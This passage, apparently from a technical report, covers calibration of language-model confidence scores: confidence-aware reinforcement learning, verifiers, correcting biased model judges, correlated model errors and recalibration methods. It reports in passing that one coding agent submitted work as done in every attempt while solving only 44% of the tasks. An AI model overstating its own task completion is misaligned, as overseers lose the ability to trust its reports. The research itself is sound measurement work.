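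Kumaran then calculated how well the confidence rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the model's decision than for correctness. For token probabilities in the models that answered directly, the difference was only 0.015, which could easily be chance. In those models, token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence ratings.

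Stated confidence could still be an estimate of correctness despite this gap. If a model withdrew every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its withdrawals perfectly, no matter how well they predicted its errors. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probability could explain. With one of the two rating formats, the remainder still predicted withdrawals (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

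The remainder of the rating therefore affects what the model does without indicating whether it is right. But the remainder could be error in the model's estimate of correctness. If the model acts on a mistaken estimate, the mistake will affect both its rating and its decision, just as a person who wrongly feels sure will both claim 90% and stand by the answer. Random error doesn't easily explain why the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in several comparisons. Whether the remainder is error or something else makes little difference to someone deciding which answers to check, since it doesn't help them either way.

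Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it answered, before it saw the prompt about withdrawing. The probes predicted whether it would withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness also depends on facts it may have learned wrongly. When Kumaran pushed the activations in the direction of low stated confidence, the model withdrew more answers. It did so even after Kumaran removed everything this direction shared with token probability, so the activity behind stated confidence seems to influence the decision.

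The figure of 0.66 is evidence against the idea that models contain a lot of unused knowledge about their errors, because it was no better than what Kumaran got by combining Gemma 4's stated confidence with its token probabilities. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found a large difference in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, on trivia questions. A probe reached 0.805, compared with 0.701 for a score based on token probabilities and only 0.554 for stated confidence. How much of a model's knowledge about its errors is missing from its stated confidence probably depends on both the model and the questions.

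In Kumaran's study, all eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points, so Kumaran doesn't claim that stated confidence is uninformative.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so the model isn't penalized for claiming 100% confidence in a guess.

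In RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward is correctness (z, which is 1 or 0) minus the Brier loss for the stated confidence q:

reward = z − (q − z)².

The last column of the table gives the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
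| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average is highest at 60%, the true probability. Replacing the Brier loss with log loss, another proper scoring rule, would not work here. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would have a negative expected reward, so the model would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which has a reward of exactly zero.

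Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence score.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and computes the reward.
3. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several responses to the same question.
4. It adjusts the model to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

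Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs of text, and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. The researchers removed one of these two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with information missing. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

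| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

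The figures for the model rewarded only for correctness are what we would expect if it claimed 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its AUROC is 0.50, and its ECE equals its error rate on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. Its ECE on HotpotQA is lower than the base model's only because it got more answers right.

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its confidence ranked answers nearly as well as on HotpotQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21. A user could still rely on the scores to choose which answers to check first, but couldn't assume that answers given 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. The model's confidence in different answers to the same unfamiliar question also often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

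RLCR's reward accounts for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip analyzing its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A separate confidence model is still a serious alternative to RLCR, though it means running two large models. In another experiment, with training on maths problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but the separate model had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR was better calibrated on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.25 against 0.33.

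### Too few examples of low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence score only if the model sometimes produces one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three small reasoning models before any confidence training. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they usually stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

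The study also proved a limit on how fast training can change a model's confidence scores. Training adjusts each score at most in proportion to how often the model already gives it in similar situations. If a model gives 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses, training will barely strengthen the lower scores that would suit its hard questions, even though the reward penalizes overconfidence.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC. The model still gave only a few different scores, all high, and training just changed how often it gave each one. This was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

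Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples of varied confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the success rate is 60%, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones get 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the model also learns to separate right responses from wrong ones. The model trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value and learns to imitate the reasoning only in right responses. Across 16 benchmarks and five kinds of confidence training, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same.

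A lack of low-confidence examples also explains the failure Jon-Paul Cacioli reports in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. He wanted Gemma 3 4B to state in one response a confidence score that would otherwise be estimated from ten. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target according to how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He preregistered a plan to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

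After this training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The model had got 963 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times. Cacioli's filter removed the questions the model always got wrong, so nearly all the remaining targets were close to 95% and the model had almost no examples of when to give lower confidence.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the successful model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1%, so the model separated right answers from wrong ones well but was poorly calibrated. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. The result needs replication, since Cacioli chose the change after seeing why the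 first attempt had failed.

The targets also contain more information than the title suggests, because setting them requires an answer key. They count right answers rather than matching ones, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5%. A target based on agreement alone would have been high.

### Self-knowledge or familiar questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from training of this kind. They trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. The researchers compared the predictions with accuracy and also with the model's consistency,

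consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. If a model gives 95% to one wrong option out of four and divides the rest equally, its consistency is about 0.82, but its accuracy is below 2%.

Before training, the models' stated predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data. Some of this improvement may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers asked the models to write a number before training but read the predictions from a probe afterward.

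One Qwen model's predictions tracked accuracy more closely in arithmetic and consistency more closely in medicine. When the model was trained and tested on arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained and tested on medicine, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered specialties left out of the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency instead.

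The worst predictions were for medical questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on these was close to zero, but it often predicted high accuracy and never predicted less than 25%, the rate for random guessing. A firm would most want a warning about errors like these, because asking the model again would usually produce the same wrong answer.

Consistency tracking appeared early in training and worked across subjects. Accuracy tracking developed later and worked only on questions like those in the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer could. This may also explain why the predictions Anthropic tested in 2022 were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

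*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also tested whether models predict their own correctness better than an outside observer can. The researchers trained two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on a broad test of academic knowledge. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The researchers found no such advantage when they withheld the answers either. This check matters because a stronger model that sees an answer can partly judge it on its merits, which might hide a small advantage from self-knowledge.

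Some of this confidence reflects more than surface cues. Consistency is a property of the model itself, and an answer that a model rarely changes is usually more likely to be right. Yax and colleagues point out that people's confidence in judgments about what they see also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. RLCR's AUROC barely drops on unfamiliar questions, which shows that some of what a model learns about its reliability can carry over to new subjects.

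The evidence that models can learn to recognise their errors in general is much weaker. A firmly held false belief may look the same inside the model as a true one, and if so, more confidence training on the model's own signals can't separate them. Training on answers marked right or wrong can help the model learn which topics it gets wrong, but in these experiments what it learned didn't extend far beyond the topics in the training data. Most of the training experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger models might do better.

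For now, a firm that wants trustworthy confidence scores on tax questions should train and test them on tax answers marked right or wrong. To find errors that the model makes consistently, the firm also needs to compare the model's answers with something other than the model's own confidence.

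## Establishing whether an answer was right

A calibration check requires judging whether each output was right, and that judgment depends on what counts as one output. If a report on a contract makes 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole report has only a 36% chance of being right. Scores of 95% on each claim and 36% on the report would both be calibrated, but a reader who applied the 95% to the whole report would greatly overestimate its chance of being right.

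### Claims, answers and completed tasks

The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of real reports. One hundred such reports would contain 2,000 claims, 100 of them wrong. If all the wrong claims are in five reports, the other 95 reports are entirely right, but if each report contains one wrong claim, no report is entirely right. Claim accuracy is 95% in both cases, so an operator who wants to know how often whole reports are right has to mark whole reports.

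Scoring each claim separately helps a reviewer find the doubtful ones. It also takes more work, because somebody has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and it can't cover missing facts that the answer should have included. A single score suits a firm that uses or rejects the answer as a whole. The firm then has to decide whether a wrong date in a footnote makes the answer wrong, and its accuracy figure may depend heavily on that decision.

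An agent's own report that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives results from 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every one of its attempts but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an outside check.

### Five kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
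|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | High to write, very low to run | Seconds to hours | Passes faults that no test covers; sometimes rejects right work |
| Database lookup | Very low, if a suitable database exists | Seconds | Outdated entries, or a match with the wrong entry |
| Expert panel | Highest per verdict | Days to weeks | Experts disagree or share a misconception |
| Later outcome | Low, if the firm already tracks it | Weeks to years | Nobody notices or reports the mistake |
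| Model judge | Low | Seconds | Passes plausible mistakes, especially ones it would make itself |

Test suites are the best studied of these, thanks to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in open-source software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Of 22 wrong fixes the study identified, 11 would have passed even the developers' full test suite. OpenAI found that some tests also fail right answers, because they check for one particular fix rather than any acceptable one.

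The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked people who maintain the software to judge such fixes. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

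These studies used different fixes, but together they suggest how much measured calibration depends on the verifier. A model that states 90% confidence in every fix that passes the tests would be underconfident by 10 points if passing the tests counts as right, almost perfectly calibrated if the fix has to behave correctly, and overconfident by about 40 points if a maintainer has to accept it. Each entry in the outcome record therefore has to name the verifier.

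The error rate of a database lookup depends on the database. A firm can check an invoice's tax number against an official register almost for free, but it can't use the register to check whether the model assigned the cost to the right department.

Experts are the usual standard for judging other verifiers, though they make mistakes, as the radiologists' results on RadLE showed. A panel can also look more reliable than it is if its members pass nearly everything. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but graders who passed 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.44. If one grader is an expert and the other is a model, the model has passed half of the ten items that the expert failed.

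Later outcomes, such as a biopsy result or a vendor's complaint about a wrong payment, are often the most convincing evidence of whether an answer was right. But they can arrive after the firm has replaced the model, and they may exist only for answers that somebody used. A lack of complaints also doesn't prove that an answer was right.

Model judges are cheap enough to mark every answer, and a language model also supplied the labels in Khan and Misri's study of Laya. The accuracy of model judges varies widely with the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of pairs, but averaged 71% on another set about safety, where guessing would give 50%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine slightly older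 models on whether one sentence follows from another. The models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of items, although Kohli chose to include many items that had divided the annotators.

### How a lenient judge distorts calibration

Suppose a model judge passes 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If true accuracy is a, the share of answers it passes is

0.98a + 0.30(1 − a) = 0.30 + 0.68a.

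A true accuracy of 80% therefore appears as 84.4%. The table shows the results if this judge marks the 1,000 answers from the firm whose model gives only three scores, assuming the judge's error rates are the same at every score.

| Score | True accuracy | Share passed | True gap | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 84.4% | +10 points | +5.6 points |
| 0.7 | 70% | 77.6% | 0 | −7.6 points |
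| 0.5 | 65% | 74.2% | −15 points | −24.2 points |
| All (mean 0.76) | 74% | 80.3% | +2 points | −4.3 points |

When the judge grades the answers, the overconfidence measured at 0.9 shrinks by almost half, and the score of 0.7 looks underconfident even though it is calibrated. The ECE rises from 0.08 to about 0.10, and the signed gap changes sign. The accuracies also move closer together, so the scores appear to separate right answers from wrong ones less well than they do.

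Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

true accuracy = (observed − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30).

For an observed 84.4%, this gives 0.544/0.68, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published the general formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the bias can go either way. With these error rates, the judge overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below about 94%. Above that level it understates accuracy, because wrong answers are so rare that it fails more right answers than it passes wrong ones.

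The correction estimates the accuracy of a group of answers, which is what calibration needs, but it can't identify which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. It also requires the judge's error rates to be correct for that group. Suppose the judge passes half of the wrong answers scored 0.9 because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model. It will then pass 88.4% of all answers at that score. If the formula still assumes that the judge passes 30% of wrong answers, it will give an accuracy of 86% instead of the true 80%.

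A model used to judge another model's answers may share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using each model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their mistakes as right whenever it had made the same ones. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

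### Estimating the judge's errors from a human sample

The 98% and 30% have to come from answers that both the judge and people have marked. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and passes 84.4% of them. The judge and a group of experts then both mark a separate random sample of 200 answers, and the experts find 158 right and 42 wrong. The judge passes 155 of the 158 right answers (98.1%) and 12 of the 42 wrong ones (28.6%). With these estimates, the formula gives an accuracy of 80.3%.

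Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, uses the same sample differently. It adjusts the judge's pass rate on the large set by the average difference between the human and model verdicts on the small one. On the small set, the judge passed 167 of the 200 answers, or 83.5%, while the experts passed 79.0%, so the judge's rate was 4.5 points too high. Subtracting 4.5 points from the judge's 84.4% pass rate on the large set gives 79.9%.

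A refined version, PPI++, lets the data decide how much to rely on the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the human-marked set).

With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the simple version. In this example the best λ is about 0.69. The table compares the methods and gives approximate margins of error, assuming a true accuracy of 80% and a judge that passes 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

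| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 84.4% | 2.2 points |
| Experts' sample alone | 79.0% | 5.5 points |
| Correction formula | 80.3% | 5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 79.9% | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.69 | 79.6% | 4.0 points |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin, but it is centred on the wrong value and its interval excludes 80%. The correction formula removes the bias, but here it is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone, because the estimate of how often the judge passes wrong answers comes from only 42 cases. The tuned estimate is clearly the most precise of the unbiased ones. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests expressing this gain as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same margin without a judge. Here it is about 375, so adding the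 judge's verdicts improves precision as much as adding about 175 human labels would.

A judge adds more when its verdicts track human ones more closely. Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between the two is at least 0.4, and considers it too poor to use below 0.2 (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*). The judge in this example reaches 0.56. Arawjo's software also does not give results from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is very low for calibration, because the margin of error on 15 answers at 80% accuracy is about 20 percentage points.

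Arawjo also warns that a judge's high agreement with people doesn't make the correction unnecessary. In simulations with numerical ratings, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect" on many of the usual measures. This is probably because a very consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards, say, longer answers can produce a statistically significant difference.

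The choice of correction matters more when accuracy changes. Suppose the firm keeps its old human sample, but next month's questions are harder and true accuracy falls to 60%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 70.8% of answers. The correction formula gives the true figure, 60%. The simple prediction-powered estimate subtracts the old average difference of about 4.4 points and gives 66.4%, because it doesn't account for the judge now having more wrong answers to pass by mistake. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations and prefer the correction formula for this reason, though they acknowledge it can be less precise.

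But the formula's assumption can also fail. Fiedler tested it with two judges marking answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured each judge by Youden's J, which is the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. The judge above would have a J of 0.68. On maths questions, one of Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. On biology questions, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's.

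Because the formula divides by J, an error of one point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of more than five points in the corrected accuracy when J is 0.18. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models in biology, the comparison ranked the less accurate model first, with high confidence. A firm therefore needs new human labels when it changes the model, and separate labels for each subject where the judge's error rates may differ.

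Such a sample usually contains few wrong answers. Jarmak describes a system whose output contains 20 defects per 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, so missing one would change the judge's estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. The firm can include more suspicious items, but then it has to weight the results to reflect how common those items are in the full output.

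It may sometimes be better to spend the whole budget on human labels. Lee and colleagues compared seven model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the corrected estimate was less precise than the average of the human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, a much smaller judge was good enough to make the corrected estimate more precise. The comparison covers the correction formula, not the tuned prediction-powered estimate.

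### Two checks that make the same mistakes

A firm that can't afford to have an expert review every answer may use two cheap checks instead. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and each check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Either check alone passes 630 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so an answer that passes it has an 87.5% chance of being right.

If the second check makes its errors independently of the first, it passes 567 of those 630 right answers and 27 of the 90 wrong ones, and the chance that a passed answer is right rises to 95%. If it always agrees with the first check, it removes nothing and the chance stays at 87.5%. A firm that wrongly assumed independence would release answers at 95% confidence when 12.5% of them were wrong, two and a half times the error rate it expected.

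The firm can use a labelled sample to find where a particular pair of checks falls between these extremes. It takes the wrong answers that one check passed and counts how many the other also passed. If the second check passes 60% of them, compared with 30% of all wrong answers, and still passes 90% of the right ones, an answer that passes both checks has a 91% chance of being right.

Different models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choices would match 33% of the time. On the larger one, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did accurate models from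 different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure in a specialised subject, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often selected a different answer.

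Two models sometimes give the same wrong answer because it is much more tempting than the other wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than chance would explain. They also measured how alike each pair's writing was, using prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' texts. On a scale where 0 is the error overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap, the pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 and the least alike 0.086. The relationship is modest, but a firm could use it to look for a dissimilar second model before it has many labelled errors.

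Researchers often convert shared errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
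| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's study, when all nine model judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. The last four judges together added about 0.2 of an independent vote. Human annotators on the same kinds of items were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people share errors too, but less than these models do.

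The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were far more accurate than the small ones, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing frontier and small models gave the most independent evidence, because the errors of a frontier judge and a small judge had a correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly worse than the three frontier judges' on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%), but it was better on the other. An inaccurate judge can still provide useful evidence if its errors are independent, but its vote should count for less than an accurate judge's.

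Checking an answer against something other than another model may make the check more independent. A register of tax numbers, for example, is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes. But independence also depends on how the check was made. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may well pass the tests while doing the wrong thing.

### Asking the same model again

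An operator can also look for errors before releasing an answer by asking the model the same question perhaps ten times, with enough randomness in its output for the answers to vary. As in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the share in the largest group is the self-consistency score. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. From the same groups, the operator can instead compute semantic entropy,

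−Σ p log p,

where p is each group's share of the answers.

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and highest if they all differ. Unlike self-consistency, it depends on how the minority answers are split. If seven of ten answers agree and the other three also agree with each other, self-consistency is 70% and semantic entropy is 0.61. If the other three all differ, self-consistency is still 70% but semantic entropy rises to 0.94. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so turning it into a confidence score requires a record of past outcomes.

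Both methods are good at detecting guesses. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as chance or worse. It can fall below chance because a self-consistent error has no variation, while many right answers have some.

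Better models may not solve this problem. In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. So as models grow, repeating a question reveals a smaller share of their errors.

In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues used repeated answers to train stated confidence in two small models. In Llama-3-8B, ECE on trivia and common-sense questions was 26.5 points before training. It fell to 10.2 when the training target was the share of right answers among ten attempts, to 11.5 when the target was based on semantic entropy, and to 7.5 when it combined right answers with the spread of wrong ones. But the combined target can be above zero even when all ten answers are wrong. It is 25% if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, and lower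 if the wrong answers are scattered. Li and colleagues wanted stated confidence to reflect how certain the model is of its answer, but a user who wants to know whether the answer is right would prefer a target of zero in both cases.

Suppose a firm asks its model 1,000 questions ten times each. On 600 questions, all ten answers agree, and the shared answer is right on 540 of them. The firm can calibrate the score by labeling these answers 90% instead of 100%, but no threshold on agreement will separate the 60 wrong answers from the 540 right ones.

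A second model may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. That is much less overlap than Kim and colleagues found, but the standard is also much stricter, because the second model had to repeat one particular wrong answer every time, in its own words rather than from a short list of options. Tan and colleagues also trained probes to detect self-consistent errors from a model's activations. A probe on the model that gave the answer had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, and adding a second model's activations raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. The probes had to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and they did worse on a different set of questions from the one used in training.

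## Recalibration experiments and thresholds for each domain

A firm that knows which of a model's past answers were right can use them to correct the model's future confidence scores. If the model gives only three scores, the correction is a short table with a new score for each. Most models give many more, so the firm has to fit a rule that covers them all. It also has to decide which answers should share a rule, and this can matter more than how it fits the rule.

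### Four ways to correct a score

Histogram binning extends the short table to any number of scores. The firm sorts its labelled answers by score, divides them into bins and computes the accuracy in each. A new answer whose score falls in bin k then gets the score

q = right answers in bin k ÷ all answers in bin k.

The method needs only a score for each past answer and a record of whether it was right, so it works with any source of confidence scores. But every answer in a bin gets the same new score, so wide bins lose some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

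Isotonic regression needs the same input but lets the data choose the bins, on the assumption that accuracy never falls as the score rises.

1. Sort the answers by score, and start with one group for each distinct score.
2. If a group has a higher accuracy than the group above it, merge the two and compute their joint accuracy.
3. Repeat until no two neighbouring groups are out of order. Each group's accuracy is its new score.

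Suppose 40 answers scored 0.6 were right 75% of the time, while 60 answers scored 0.7 were right 70% of the time. The method merges the two groups, which have 72 right answers out of 100, and gives both scores the new value 0.72.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

q = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

Here c is the old score, logit(c) is ln(c/(1 − c)), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result back into a probability. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b shifts all the scores up or down. The firm picks the a and b that give the lowest log loss on its labelled answers. For example, with a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.78 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.57.

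Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, T, but needs the probability the model gave to every option, along with the option that was right. It replaces each probability p_i with

p_i^(1/T) ÷ Σ p_j^(1/T).

This is the same as dividing the model's raw outputs, called logits, by T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a model gives three options 90%, 8% and 2%. At T = 2 these become 69%, 21% and 10%, and at T = 0.5 the first option rises to 99%. The firm again chooses the T with the lowest log loss. Accuracy doesn't change, because the same option ranks highest at any T.

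A chatbot that writes "90%" gives no probabilities for the other options, so its operator can't use temperature scaling in this form. The closest substitute is Platt scaling with the intercept b fixed at zero.

### When one temperature is enough

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposed temperature scaling and compared it with other methods on 19 combinations of a classifier and a data set, mostly of images. ECE before recalibration was typically 4% to 10%. Temperature scaling lowered it in every case except one, a news classifier whose ECE was already below 1%. It did better than both histogram binning and isotonic regression in 13 cases. For one 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

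More flexible methods didn't help, and some made calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which generalises Platt scaling to many categories, has 10,100 adjustable numbers when there are 100 categories. Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 labelled images, and the 110-layer network's ECE rose to 25.5%. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each category, the multipliers came out nearly equal. The networks were overconfident by a similar factor across categories, so one number could correct most of the error. This overconfidence probably arises because a large network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still reduce its log loss by becoming more confident.

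These were favourable conditions. Each classifier did one job, and there were usually thousands of labelled examples from the same source as the test data. A general-purpose model does many jobs and may be overconfident in some and underconfident in others.

### Laya: two errors that cancel

Most of the recent evidence on this problem comes from decision models such as Laya, which return a probability for each option without generating text. TypeSafe AI's Jev introduced the format in 2026, and Laya is an open model of the same kind with 421 million parameters. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 items from seven sets, covering support tickets, hardware failures, sentiment, urgency and messages in twelve languages. They grouped the items by type of question and number of options rather than by subject.

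| Group | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with its own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | 63% | 69% | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Choice, 12 options | 270 | 95% | 72% | 0.225 | 0.059 |
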